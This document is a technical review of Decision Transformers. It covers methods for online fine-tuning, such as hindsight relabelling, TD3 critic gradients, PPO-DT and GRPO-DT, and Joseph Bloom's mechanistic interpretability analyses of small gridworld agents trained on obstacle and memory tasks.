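The second step is hindsight return relabelling, which Srivastava and colleagues had already used in their 2019 online algorithm. If the agent is given a target return of 10 but earns only 3, the episode is added to the data with a return of 3. On Hopper, training without relabelling soon stopped improving, at a mediocre return.

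Across eight locomotion datasets, 200,000 online steps raised ODT's average score by 6.2 points and the average score of IQL, a value-based method, by 0.7. Both ended at about 75. More than half of ODT's gain came from Hopper's medium dataset, where its score rose from 67.0 to 97.5. A version of ODT without random actions became unstable and got worse as training went on.

Fine-tuning also made ODT less responsive to its target return. On Hopper before fine-tuning, raising the target raised the return achieved until the target reached about 0.85 on the paper's scale. After fine-tuning, the return had already levelled off at a target of about 0.1. Every new episode starts from the same high target, so as the policy settles, the buffer fills with similar returns and the model has less variation to learn from.

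### Adding gradients from a critic

The supervised loss works less well when the initial model is poor. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, show why with a one-step problem in which the action is a number $a$ between −1 and 1. The reward is $(a+1)^2$ for $a \le 0$ and $1 - 2a$ for $a > 0$, so the best action is 0, with a reward of 1. All the recorded actions lie near −1, where the reward is about 0, or near 1, where it is about −1.

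A Decision Transformer learns to predict an action from a return. In an example with two groups of data, a straight line through the groups gives an action of −3 for a return of 1. The action limits cut this to −1, so the model keeps repeating a poor action. To improve, it needs the opposite relation, how the return changes with the action. A critic can learn that moving from −0.9 to −0.8 raises the reward from 0.01 to 0.04, and following that slope moves the action towards 0. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the Online Decision Transformer (ODT) never found the reward peak, while a version with a critic found it quickly.

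They also argue that high targets are rare in poor data, which loosens the bound that Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved. But a loose bound does not mean that the model must fall short of its target, so the toy problem is the more convincing argument.

Their method adds the critic's estimate $Q$ to the supervised loss with a small weight:

$$\text{loss} = (\hat{a} - a)^2 - 0.1\,Q(s, \hat{a})$$

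where $\hat{a}$ is the predicted action. The critics come from TD3, a standard method that trains two of them and uses the lower estimate to avoid overrating actions.

| Data before fine-tuning | ODT | TD3 gradients only | ODT with TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 29.1 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 2.2 | 68.6 | 59.4 |
| 12 locomotion datasets, average | 55.1 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
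| 4 small and medium AntMaze datasets, average | 4.0 | 29.1 | 93.2 |

On locomotion tasks, adding the supervised loss to the TD3 gradients barely improved results. The loss appears essential in AntMaze, but there the combined model also started fine-tuning from an average score of 42, while the TD3-only model started from 0. On the robot-hand tasks, TD3 alone often failed. Yan and colleagues suggest that this was probably because it could not recover from a poor policy reached while exploring. In the two largest mazes, the combined method scored 0, while IQL scored 51 and 71.

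### PPO and GRPO from first principles

In *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, Luo and Zhu (2026) dropped the supervised loss from fine-tuning and used two policy-gradient methods, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The advantage $\hat{A}$ measures how much better or worse than expected the action turned out.

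Because collecting episodes is expensive, the program makes several updates with each batch, and after the first one the policy has changed. Suppose the old policy stepped right 20% of the time in some state and the new one does so 30% of the time. The batch then contains too few right steps to represent the new policy, and each should count 1.5 times. That weight is the probability ratio:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, g)}$$

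Large ratios make the estimate unreliable, so both methods limit them and maximise

$$\min\left(w\hat{A},\; \text{clip}(w, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2:

| Ratio | Advantage | Value used | Effect on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +1 | 1.1 | continues to rise |
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.2 (clipped) | no further push, since it has risen enough |
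| 0.5 | −1 | −0.8 (clipped) | no further push, since it has fallen enough |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | falls, with no limit on the weight |

The two methods differ in how they compute the advantage. PPO trains a second network to predict the return from each state and compares the outcome with that prediction. GRPO, which comes from the training of language models, makes several attempts from the same starting point and compares them with each other:

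$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Four attempts that earn 2, 4, 4 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

### How relabelling spoils the ratio

In a Decision Transformer, both probabilities in the ratio are conditioned on the return-to-go $g$. Suppose the model acts with a target of 10, steps left with probability 0.5, and ends the episode with a return of 3. Relabelling changes the stored $g$ from 10 to 3. When the program then looks up the old probability of stepping left, it uses $g = 3$ and might get 0.01 instead of 0.5.

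The batch is now misleading even before the first update. The old and new policies are still the same, so the ratio is 1, which implies that the action needs no correction. But the model sampled the action at a target of 10, where it was fifty times as likely as at 3.

After a small update, the ratio itself goes wrong:

| Condition | Old probability | New probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target during the rollout, 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
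| Return after relabelling, 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3.00 |

Clipping removes the action from the update if it was good, even though its probability at the real target has barely changed, while a bad action gets three times the weight. The supervised loss avoids this problem because it contains no old probability and needs only the return that actually followed the action. TD3's critic doesn't use the ratio either, so relabelling was harmless in the earlier methods.

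Yan and colleagues had already tried PPO without success. They attributed the failure to a very small denominator, which arose because returns and context lengths differed between acting and training. To test relabelling, Luo and Zhu ran GRPO with and without it. With relabelling, performance on Hopper improved briefly and then collapsed, and a robot hand never learned to open a door. Without it, both tasks trained well.

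The different context lengths may still have contributed to the PPO failure. Luo and Zhu set the context length to 1 during fine-tuning on 14 of their 17 datasets, which largely removes that mismatch too. Most of their fine-tuned models therefore receive only the current target and state, so the results provide little evidence about a transformer's memory.

### The other changes to GRPO

Keeping the original target was not enough to make GRPO work. When Luo and Zhu gave every action in an episode the same advantage, the model failed to learn on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Their method, GRPO-DT, instead compares short stretches:

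1. Run full episodes at a high target, and leave that target in the data.
2. Pick restart points in stored episodes, favouring states where the model's action distribution is widest.
3. Reset the simulator to each of these states and make eight attempts of 3 to 15 steps, depending on the task.
4. Continue each attempt for another 30 to 400 steps, using the model's average action to reduce noise, and add up the discounted rewards.
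5. Compute advantages within each group of eight, and update the model on the short attempts only.

The attempts in a group must start from the same state, because otherwise a high reward could be due to an easier start. Training was much less stable when Luo and Zhu mixed the starting states. Choosing uncertain restart points sped up learning compared with choosing random ones. Cutting the evaluation in step 4 too short made training unstable or led to collapse.

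Luo and Zhu also used one ratio for a whole attempt, the product of its per-step ratios, because the advantage applies to the whole attempt. This worked better than separate ratios but only suits short stretches. If every step's ratio were 1.02, the product would be 1.35 after 15 steps and about 400 million after 1,000. Some language-model training takes the geometric mean instead, which would bring the ratio back to 1.02. Luo and Zhu found that the plain product worked better, possibly because clipping then discards outdated attempts sooner.

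Each ablation covers only one or a few tasks, so there is less evidence for any single change than for the full method.

### Results from random and medium data

PPO-DT applies the same idea with PPO. It keeps the original target and uses full episodes and a value network instead of groups. The comparison below uses three seeds per method. DT is the model before fine-tuning, and the random datasets come from an untrained policy.

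| Data before fine-tuning | DT | IQL | ODT | ODT with TD3 | PPO-DT | GRPO-DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 2.1 | 41.0 | 30.4 | 83.3 | 107.0 | 99.2 |
| Walker, random | 4.5 | 22.8 | 10.9 | 83.0 | 108.7 | 100.3 |
| Ant, random | 31.4 | 58.7 | 19.1 | 80.6 | 107.5 | 120.7 |
| Medium and medium-replay (6) | 59.9 | 102.2 | 85.1 | 111.2 | 116.7 | 129.6 |
| Adroit robot hand (6) | 13.6 | 25.2 | 8.1 | 97.9 | 65.2 | 109.2 |
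| AntMaze, fixed start and goal | 50.0 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 96.1 |
| AntMaze, varied start and goal | 65.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 | 99.4 | 47.0 | 97.7 |

Starting from models trained on random data that could barely move, both pure methods, GRPO-DT and PPO-DT, reached expert level, but ODT did not. Across all 17 datasets, the average score was 114.5 for GRPO-DT, 100.0 for ODT with TD3 and 86.0 for PPO-DT. GRPO-DT beat ODT with TD3 on 14 of the datasets.

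PPO-DT failed completely on several datasets, which is not apparent from its average score. It scored 94.1 on one of the two door datasets but 0.2 on the other. On both pen-turning datasets and both mazes, it ended below the model it started from. Its score in the first maze fell from 50 to 0. A sparse reward would make such a fall hard to reverse, because once the robot stops reaching the goal, every episode earns 0 and there is no way to tell from the data which actions are better.

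GRPO-DT did not collapse in that way, but its scores varied widely on some datasets. On Hopper's medium-replay data it scored 83.6, below every other fine-tuned method, with a standard deviation of 20.8. On Walker's random data the standard deviation was 33.

The baselines also warrant some caution. ODT scores 89.3 in the first maze here and 88.5 in its original paper, but Yan and colleagues reported 15.9. Luo and Zhu used Yan and colleagues' code for ODT, so differences in training length or between runs seem able to change a score by more than 70 points.

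These scores also don't measure whether the models still follow their targets. Fine-tuning used one high target per task, such as 7,200 on Hopper, and without relabelling, the new episodes give the model no examples of low targets. Even with relabelling, ODT had lost most of its response to the target, so a user who needs control over the return should plot a new calibration curve after fine-tuning.

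### Environment access and compute

GRPO-DT uses many environment steps to achieve its scores. Each round makes 512 short attempts, and on Hopper each attempt can take 15 steps plus 400 for evaluation. The total can reach about 212,000 steps per round, more than ODT's entire online budget in its 2022 evaluation. ODT collects one episode of at most 1,000 steps per round, and PPO-DT collects eight episodes per round on the locomotion tasks.

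Luo and Zhu acknowledge that their methods need several to tens of times more interaction, but their learning curves are plotted against rounds, which hides the difference. ODT with TD3 could well do better in a comparison at equal numbers of environment steps.

They count compute as an advantage, reporting 8 × 256 gradient updates per round for their approach and 256 × 300 for ODT with TD3. Both use a batch size of 256, so these figures probably mean 8 and 300 updates. Either way, their approach uses about 37 times fewer updates, but this comparison leaves out the compute needed to run the transformer to choose an action at every additional environment step.

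The need for resets is a harder limit, because a physical robot or a phone network cannot return to an exact earlier state as a simulator can. For these systems, Luo and Zhu replaced the repeated attempts with a TD3 critic that scores several candidate actions in the same state. They tested this variant only on Ant's medium-replay data, where it did well. It needs far fewer environment steps, but it also needs a critic, which GRPO had made unnecessary.

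## A one-layer model trained to avoid moving obstacles

The methods described so far are meant to raise scores. Joseph Bloom, whose work includes *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, wanted a Decision Transformer small enough that he could analyze its inner workings. He built one in 2023 as his final project for ARENA, a machine-learning course, after Paul Colognese suggested the topic and wrote the initial project description.

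### The task

The task comes from MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. According to the library's page, Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles*, the agent has to cross an empty room to a green goal square without hitting any moving obstacles. It can turn left, turn right or step forward, and it sees a patch of 7 by 7 squares. The obstacles move at random at every step, whatever the agent does. In the version Joseph used, the goal and the size of the room never change.

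Reaching the goal after $n$ steps, with a time limit of $N$ steps, pays

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{n}{N}$$

A collision gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, and running out of time gives 0. Walking into a wall also counts as a collision, according to Joseph's post. He cut off recorded episodes at 300 steps. If the formula used the same limit, an agent received 0.90 for reaching the goal in 33 steps, 0.80 for reaching it in 67, and 0.30 for reaching it in 233.

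All the reward arrives at the last step, so the return-to-go is constant throughout an episode. The target also stays constant during a rollout, because there is no reward to subtract until the episode ends. A target of −1 corresponds to crashing, a target of 0 to surviving without reaching the goal, and a high positive target to reaching the goal quickly.

### Recordings from an agent that was still learning

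Joseph collected training data by training an agent with PPO and saving its episodes while it learned, so the dataset ranges from early failures to competent play. He says sampling agents of chosen quality would have been better, but saving the episodes was much quicker.

That shortcut affected the model. An agent that has learned the task finishes quickly, so the data contain far more returns near 0.8 than near 0.3. The Decision Transformer also tends to go around the grid clockwise. In the comments under his post, Joseph guessed that the PPO agent had succeeded by going clockwise, that training reinforced the habit, and that clockwise episodes then dominated the data.

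One commenter, Victor, proposed training several agents of different quality and mixing their episodes, so that everyone knows what the dataset contains. He had tried something similar in a simple game about crossing a frozen lake, using data from a competent agent and from random actions. His model copied the competent agent when asked for a return of 1 and gave all actions the same probability when asked for 0. Joseph agreed that this was the right approach in the long run.

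### Choosing and simplifying the model

Joseph varied the number of layers (0, 1 or 2), the width (32, 64 or 128), the number of attention heads (2 or 4) and the context length (1, 3 or 9 timesteps). The model that most reliably performed well had one layer, a width of 128, two heads and a context of one timestep. He gives no scores for the other models, so it is hard to say how close they came.

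A model with no layers has no attention, so it could not have followed its target. The success of the model with a single timestep of context is more surprising, because removing the history greatly reduced the score on Atari. But the PPO agent Joseph used responded only to the current observation, according to the project's documentation. Earlier steps could therefore help predict its next action only indirectly, for example by indicating how far its training had progressed.

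He had removed LayerNorm and the tanh functions and had not implemented a learning-rate schedule, so the model trained without two of the usual protections against instability. The one-layer model evidently still trained well enough, but the 12-layer transformers of Parisotto and colleagues suggest that deeper models might not. *src.decision_transformer package*, the project's code documentation, describes a learning-rate scheduler with warm-up in the later code.

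### Object types as plain numbers

MiniGrid describes each square with three integers, for object type, colour and door state. Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* lists the object types as 1 for an empty square, 2 for a wall, 6 for a ball (the obstacles in this task) and 8 for a goal. The colours include 1 for green, 2 for blue and 5 for grey.

These numbers are only labels, but Joseph fed them to the network as quantities. He flattened the 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 integers into one list and multiplied them by learned weights, so the value for an obstacle was three quarters of the value for a goal. He hadn't thought about this until well into the analysis, and calls it "really dumb". Lava, which doesn't occur in this task, is numbered 9, so for an agent trained this way in a room with lava, the value for the goal would be eight ninths of the value for lava.

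The early models avoided the obstacles, but they also avoided the goal. The object numbering makes this mistake easy because the goal's number is a third higher than an obstacle's. If training produces a rule that lowers the score for "forward" in proportion to the number of the object ahead, the rule penalises the goal more than an obstacle.

To see what the final model had learned, Joseph measured how the weights for the square directly in front of the agent affect the score for "forward" minus the score for "right". Each unit of the object number adds 0.27 to this difference, and each unit of the colour number subtracts 0.742.

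| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Effect on "forward" minus "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.27 × 2 − 0.742 × 5 = −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.27 × 6 − 0.742 × 2 = 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 0.27 × 8 − 0.742 × 1 = 1.42 |

The embedding alone therefore detects walls strongly, pulls the agent weakly toward the goal, and hardly reacts to obstacles. It recognises walls mostly by their colour, because grey happens to have the highest number. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, since many other squares in the view also have weights large enough to matter.

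The encoding allowed a better rule. With a colour weight of −1.2 instead of −0.742, an obstacle would score −0.78 and the goal 0.96, which are the right signs for achieving a high return. But this rule depends on the obstacles being blue and the goal being green. A linear rule that used only the object number could not favour the empty square (1) and the goal (8) while discouraging walls (2) and obstacles (6).

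#### Oversampling the last step

Joseph got the agent to enter the goal by training more often on the last step of each trajectory. The step into the goal happens once per successful episode, so in a 67-step episode it makes up 1.5% of the examples. A model can get that step wrong every time and still have a low average loss.

An example command in Joseph's documentation trains a model of the same shape on this task, though perhaps not the exact one he analysed. It sets the probability of sampling from the end to 0.1. If one sample in ten is always a last step, the share of samples that are last steps rises from 1.5% to about 11% for a 67-step episode.

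This trick also changes the action frequencies that the model learns. Suppose the recorded agent, when facing the goal in successful episodes, stepped forward 80% of the time and turned away 20%, coming back later. Only the forward steps end the episode, so oversampling them would raise their share in the training data to about 97%. This is useful for an agent that should reach the goal, but it makes the model a less faithful imitation of its data. Oversampling likewise makes the model more likely to step into obstacles at a target of −1.

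One-hot encoding instead removes the cause by giving each category its own input, which is 1 if the category is present and 0 otherwise. The version in Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* uses 20 inputs per square: 11 for the object type, six for the colour and three for the door state. A grey wall sets one input in each group to 1. The network can then learn independent weights for obstacles and goals. The encoding increases the total input from 147 numbers to 980.

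Joseph thought oversampling would be unnecessary with one-hot inputs, but he still recommended it to speed up training on MiniGrid tasks. He later repeated the analysis with a better encoding and told a commenter that the results were mostly similar and a little easier to interpret. So the encoding fault probably explains the odd weights and the early avoidance of the goal, but not the model's overall organisation. His next model also used a sparse encoding.

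### The S-shaped calibration curve

For the calibration curve, Joseph ran 500 episodes at each target return. At a target of −1, the agent reliably crashed. At 0 it mostly survived until time ran out, and at high targets it reliably reached the goal. Between these points, the curve deviated from the diagonal in an S shape.

Much of this follows from the returns in the data. No episode can end with a return between −1 and 0, so none can match a target of −0.5. By default, the calibration function in *src.decision_transformer package* tests 21 targets, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and nine of them fall in this gap. Joseph reasonably argued against judging the model on those nine.

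Low positive targets are a fairer test, and the model missed them. When given a target of 0.3, it earned closer to 0.8. Joseph's post offers two reasons. First, the agent has to reach the goal at a specific late step to earn exactly 0.3, and randomly moving obstacles can delay it. Second, the training data contain few such slow successes.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, questioned the first reason in the comments. He wrote that random obstacles might keep the agent from arriving after exactly 14 steps, but that it should still be able to arrive after 10 to 18, and the errors could average out. Joseph conceded that this might be right with unlimited data. He thought the scarcity of low positive returns mattered more, and added that arriving at the wrong time probably adds little to the training loss compared with crashing when the target is positive. The model might therefore use little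 of its capacity for timing.

Turner's explanation is more convincing. The curve shows averages over 500 episodes, so random delays should mainly widen the spread around the target. Delays also lower the return by making the agent late, but here the return was too high. Scarcity would explain the high return, because a model with few examples at 0.3 would fall back on the behaviour it had seen most often, which earned about 0.8. Adding slow successes to the dataset and plotting the curve again would show which explanation is right.

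### Which component does what

A model needs a different combination of behaviours to follow each of the three kinds of target. Joseph used 0.90 as the high target because the time penalty makes a return of 1 impossible.

| Behaviour | Target −1 | Target 0 | Target 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids walls | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoids obstacles | no | yes | yes |
| Avoids the goal | yes | yes | no |

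At a target of −1, the agent could also have crashed into a wall, but it apparently didn't. The embedding arithmetic suggests that a large penalty for walls prevented this. The penalty enters at the observation token, before attention has brought in the target, so it is equally strong whatever return the user requests.

To find the source of the other behaviours, he played the game himself in an app that displayed the model's internal activity, and disabled one component at a time. Disabling here means replacing the component's output with its average, although setting it to zero gave similar results. These are the examples he reports:

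| Disabled component | Target | Situation | Probability of "forward" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | −1 | facing the goal from the top | about 0 | 0.48 |
| Head 1 | 0.90 | facing an obstacle | about 0 | 0.90 |
| MLP | −1 | facing the goal from the left | about 0 | 0.88 |

Head 1 keeps the agent away from obstacles at zero or positive targets, but doesn't push it into them at a target of −1. Head 0 keeps the agent out of the goal at targets of −1 and 0, but doesn't draw it in at positive targets. The MLP amplifies both heads. When Joseph disabled a head, the MLP's contribution also shrank, so each of these probabilities reflects both the head's direct effect and the reduced amplification.

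Head 0 handles goal avoidance when the agent approaches from the top, and the MLP handles it when the agent approaches from the left. This split would be unexpected in a model with a single internal signal for "goal ahead". The room's layout may explain it, because the goal is always in the corner and the surrounding walls look different from each side.

#### How head 1 stops the agent at an obstacle

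Joseph also traced obstacle avoidance through the weights of head 1, which can attend to the target return and the observation. The head's QK circuit has negative weights for the square ahead (−0.244 for the object number, −0.217 for the colour number), so anything in front of the agent shifts attention from the return towards the observation. The OV circuit then lowers the score for "forward" when the object number ahead is high, with weights of −0.864 for the object and 0.168 for the colour.

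He did the arithmetic only for the embedding, but the same sums work here:

| Square ahead | Effect on attention to the return | Effect on "forward" through the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| Wall | −1.57 | −0.89 |
| Obstacle | −1.90 | −4.85 |
| Goal | −2.17 | −6.74 |

The last column shows that head 1 complements the embedding. Head 1 strongly discourages a step into an obstacle, where the embedding is neutral. It treats a wall almost like an empty square, which does no harm because the embedding already handles walls.

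The circuit must also depend on the target return. Without LayerNorm, the return enters the head as a number times a fixed vector, so the attention effect should change sign when the target is negative. An obstacle would increase attention to the return at a target of −1 and reduce it at 0.90. That fits the finding that head 1 stops the agent only at zero or positive targets, although constant terms and the step number also affect attention.

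Joseph adds that attending less to the return removes a push forwards, because the return's embedding lines up with "forward" minus "right" (a product of 1.13 per unit of return). This is less certain, because the 1.13 figure leaves out the transformation the head applies to the embedding before writing it to the observation token.

The analysis doesn't fully explain why the agent enters the goal. By these weights, head 1 should hold the agent back from a goal even more than from an obstacle, since the goal's value of 8 is larger than the obstacle's 6, yet at a target of 0.90 the agent walks straight in. Something must outweigh head 1's effect. An obvious candidate is the embedding, which favors moving toward the goal, perhaps together with weights on other squares, but the post doesn't fully trace that path. The obstacle circuit is the best-supported part of the analysis, and even that account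 covers only one of the 49 squares.

The clear-cut ablation results surprised both Turner and Joseph. However, the three probabilities come from hand-picked situations, and Joseph describes the whole analysis as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence. Running full episodes with head 1 disabled, at several targets and from many starting positions, would show how much the collision avoidance depends on that head.

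### Performing well long before it was interpretable

Joseph kept training long after the loss had stopped falling meaningfully because he wanted weight decay to favour a general solution over a memorised one. When two sets of weights fit the data equally well, their prediction loss is the same, but weight decay keeps shrinking weights that don't improve the predictions. This task has no doors, so the door-state inputs are always zero, and in the final model their weights had shrunk to around $10^{-38}$.

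Joseph reports some evidence that the model performed well long before it was interpretable, while the loss had plateaued. If so, a researcher who stopped training at the plateau, or even at the best rollout return, would have had a good agent that was harder to analyse. The example command in his documentation sets weight decay to 0.001, between the values Chen and colleagues used for robots and for Atari. The unusual part is therefore probably the length of training (5,000 epochs in that command) and not the strength of the decay.

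This remark is interesting, but Joseph's post doesn't test it. The post doesn't compare early and late models or include a long run without weight decay, though Joseph proposed saving checkpoints to study the effect properly. He also says he adjusted the hyperparameters to make the model as interpretable as possible. That was sensible for his purpose, but it means we can infer little from his clean result about how often ordinary training would produce one.

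#### The diversity hypothesis

Longer training can't help when the data fit several explanations equally well. Joseph refers here to the diversity hypothesis from *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study of game-playing networks. It holds that interpretable features tend to form if and only if the training data are diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction.

The obstacle room has little variety. The goal is always green and in the corner, and the walls always come in rows. A model can therefore recognise the goal by its object number, its colour, the walls around it, or all of these together. Each option fits the recordings equally well, so the network may not learn one that a person would recognise. He attributes some of the details he couldn't explain to this lack of variety. The hypothesis fits what he saw, including the split in goal avoidance, but he couldn't test it with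 only one environment. A test would require a second model trained with the goal in different places and colours.

### Why larger models are harder

This model lacks much of what makes Decision Transformers difficult to analyse. It has a single layer, so no head can build on the output of a head in an earlier layer. Its context is one timestep, so it has no memory and its own past mistakes never appear in its input. It has three possible actions, and the target stays constant throughout the episode. Joseph calls the result only weak evidence that interpretability will work on more complicated Decision Transformers, and he told Turner that he saw no strong reason to expect such neat localisation in larger ones.

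Later work has applied other methods to models closer to those used in practice. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) notes that there are fewer tools for Decision Transformers than for language models, and inspects attention patterns in a model with at least six layers. Those patterns show where a head attends but not what it writes, which was the informative part of the obstacle circuit. A more recent study, *How Intrinsic Motivation Shapes Learned Representations in Decision Transformers*, compares statistics of embeddings, such as their size and how much they overlap. This method scales more easily than tracing circuits by hand, but it doesn't link particular actions to particular components.

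The difficulty extends beyond Decision Transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the internal mechanisms of AI models, still lists scalability and generalisability among the field's open problems.

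## A three-layer model trained on a memory task

In the obstacle room, the agent could always act on what it saw at that moment. Joseph Bloom's next model, MemoryDT, had to use information from earlier in the episode. He presented it in May 2023 in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*. That October, he and Jay Bailey, a software engineer, published a closer analysis.

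### The task

Farama Foundation's *Memory* describes the environment, which is also part of MiniGrid. The agent starts in a small room with an object and goes through a narrow hallway that ends in a split. Each end of the split has an object, and the agent has to go to the one that matches the first object. In Bloom's version, the two targets are a key and a ball. Episodes differ only in whether the first object, called the instruction, is a key or a ball, and in which target is on the left.

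The best route is four steps forward, a turn and one more step forward. Success earns the same time-discounted reward as in the obstacle room, while going to the wrong object or running out of time gives 0. Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, give the highest possible return as 0.892, which fits six steps under a time limit of 50, since 1 − 0.9 × 6/50 = 0.892.

| Instruction | Target on the left | Target on the right | Correct turn |
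|---|---|---|---|
| Key | key | ball | left |
| Key | ball | key | right |
| Ball | key | ball | right |
| Ball | ball | key | left |

The agent needs both facts to know which way to turn. Let $A$ be "the instruction is a key" and $B$ be "the ball is on the left". The agent should turn left if exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is true, and right otherwise. This rule is called an exclusive or (XOR).

No weighted sum can express this rule. Suppose true is 1 and false is 0, and the model turns left when $w_A A + w_B B + c$ is positive and right when it is negative. Adding the inequalities for the two left-turn cases gives $w_A + w_B + 2c > 0$, but adding those for the two right-turn cases gives $w_A + w_B + 2c < 0$, which is a contradiction. A nonlinear part of the network therefore has to combine the two facts.

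The model also has to remember the instruction. From the starting square, the agent's 7 × 7 view includes the instruction right beside it and both targets further ahead. At the junction, the targets are still in view, but the instruction is behind the agent. A model with a context of one timestep, which was enough in the obstacle room, would have to guess which target is correct.

MemoryDT's context covers nine timesteps, and the start is only four steps before the junction. In a much longer corridor, the instruction would fall outside the context before the agent reached the junction. *Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) left the plain Decision Transformer out of its main memory tests because it cannot solve them without a longer context. The paper added a small network that stores information by updating its own weights during the episode, and the combined model learned dependencies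 20 times longer than its context window. Its performance still depended on how the observations presented the information. The model repeated a sequence of ten items perfectly when each item came with a number that later appeared as a prompt, but it got more than half of the items wrong when the only prompt was a single signal to start.

*Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023) also uses MiniGrid's memory task as a benchmark, with the Decision Transformer as one of the baselines.

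### Finding an agent to produce the data

Joseph Bloom first tried to generate the trajectories with a transformer trained online using PPO, which his project documentation had listed as a next step. He later wrote that he had lost time on this "without much expertise" and had put it aside. He doesn't report his settings or whether he tried the gates and other changes that stabilise online transformer training, so his failure is weak evidence about what a specialist could have achieved.

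He switched to the agent from *BabyAI* (2018), a platform for gridworld tasks with written instructions. That agent processes its observations with a convolutional network and the instruction with a GRU, a small recurrent network, and keeps its memory in an LSTM. The task required memory, and the PPO agent from Bloom's earlier project had none, so it would have had to guess at the junction.

Bloom trained the BabyAI agent with PPO until it reliably solved the task, then recorded 24,000 episodes. He sampled actions at a temperature of 1 for a third of the episodes and at a temperature of 5 for the rest.

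#### What temperature does to the data

The agent computes a score $z_a$ for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, in which $\tau$ is the temperature:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 reproduces the agent as PPO trained it. A temperature of 5 divides every score by 5, which shrinks the differences between actions. Suppose that at the junction the correct turn has a score of 10, the wrong turn 0, and each of the five other actions, which achieve nothing there, a score of 5:

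| Action | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct turn | 10 | 96.7% | 33.6% |
| Wrong turn | 0 | 0.004% | 4.5% |
| Five other actions together | 5 each | 3.3% | 61.8% |

At temperature 5, this agent usually wastes the step and tries again from the same place. It makes the wrong turn about a thousand times as often as before, but the correct turn is still seven times as likely as the wrong one. The recordings therefore include failures as well as episodes that go off course but end well. The recordings in the driving example had no episodes of the second kind. Bloom says the high temperature pushed the agent away from its usual behaviour but let some episodes demonstrate recovery.

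The useless actions are a by-product of PPO. MiniGrid has seven actions, and four of them (pick up, drop, toggle and done) don't help in this task. PPO's objective usually includes an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading probability across actions. With a 50-step limit, a wasted step lowers the return by only 0.018, and Bloom found that the agent gave up these small amounts of return to get the bonus. Sampling at temperature 5 then made the useless actions much more common.

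Mixing two temperatures also means that the history is evidence of which version of the agent is acting. Before the first action, an episode has a two-thirds chance of coming from the noisy version. If we assume for simplicity that the probabilities in the table apply at every step, four correct actions in a row lower that chance to 3%, while a single useless action at the start raises it to 97%. A good predictor should therefore imitate the competent version after a run of correct actions and the noisy version after an early useless one.

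When Bloom overrode the model's choices and steered the agent off its usual route, the model seemed to imitate the noisy agent, and its preferences became much more diffuse when the target return was 0. The model can learn only so much from the recorded recoveries, because most of the actions that follow a mistake in the data are also noisy. Returning to temperature 1 after each mistake would have recorded competent recoveries instead.

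### The model and its inputs

MemoryDT has three layers, a 256-dimensional residual stream, and eight 32-dimensional attention heads per layer. Its context holds 26 tokens: three for each of nine timesteps, minus the last action, which the model has to predict. Bloom says the model has over a million parameters.

Each observation consists of 7 × 7 × 20 = 980 yes/no inputs, in place of the integer codes that had distorted the one-layer model. An input might stand for "key at (2,6)" or "green at (2,6)". The first number is the column and the second is the row in the agent's view, with the agent itself always at (3,6). Every input has its own learned vector $f$, and the observation's embedding is the sum of the vectors for whatever is present:

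$$O_t = \sum_{i,j,c} I(i,j,c)\, f_{i,j,c}$$

Here $I$ is 1 if item $c$ is at column $i$ and row $j$, and 0 otherwise. Nothing built into the model specifies that two squares are neighbours, or that a key in one square is the same kind of thing as a key in another, so it has to learn such relations from the recordings. No input represents "the instruction is a key" either, so if the network uses that concept, training must have produced it.

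Bloom kept LayerNorm this time, along with GeLU, the smooth nonlinear function inside the MLPs, though he wrote that he wished he didn't need them. LayerNorm already makes the model harder to analyze, and GeLU adds to the difficulty because its nonlinearity prevents an analyst from simply multiplying an MLP's weight matrices together. Bloom does not compare MemoryDT with a version that lacks them, so we don't know how much they contributed to its performance.

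Training did not apply weight decay to the embeddings, which also made them harder to interpret. The vectors for objects that rarely or never appear stayed close to their random starting values, whereas in the one-layer model, decay had shrunk unused weights almost to zero. When Bloom and Bailey compared MemoryDT's vectors, they had to filter out the short ones for part of the analysis.

### A return token that never changes

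As in the obstacle room, the target return stays constant throughout the episode. By the time the agent reaches the junction, every timestep in the context has the same return, including the padding before the start, which the program fills with copies of it.

These repeated tokens add no information, but they complicate the analysis. An attention head can read the target from any copy, so disabling one copy may have no effect even if the model relies heavily on the target. To test a different target, an analyst has to change all copies together, because the training data never contained different targets in one sequence.

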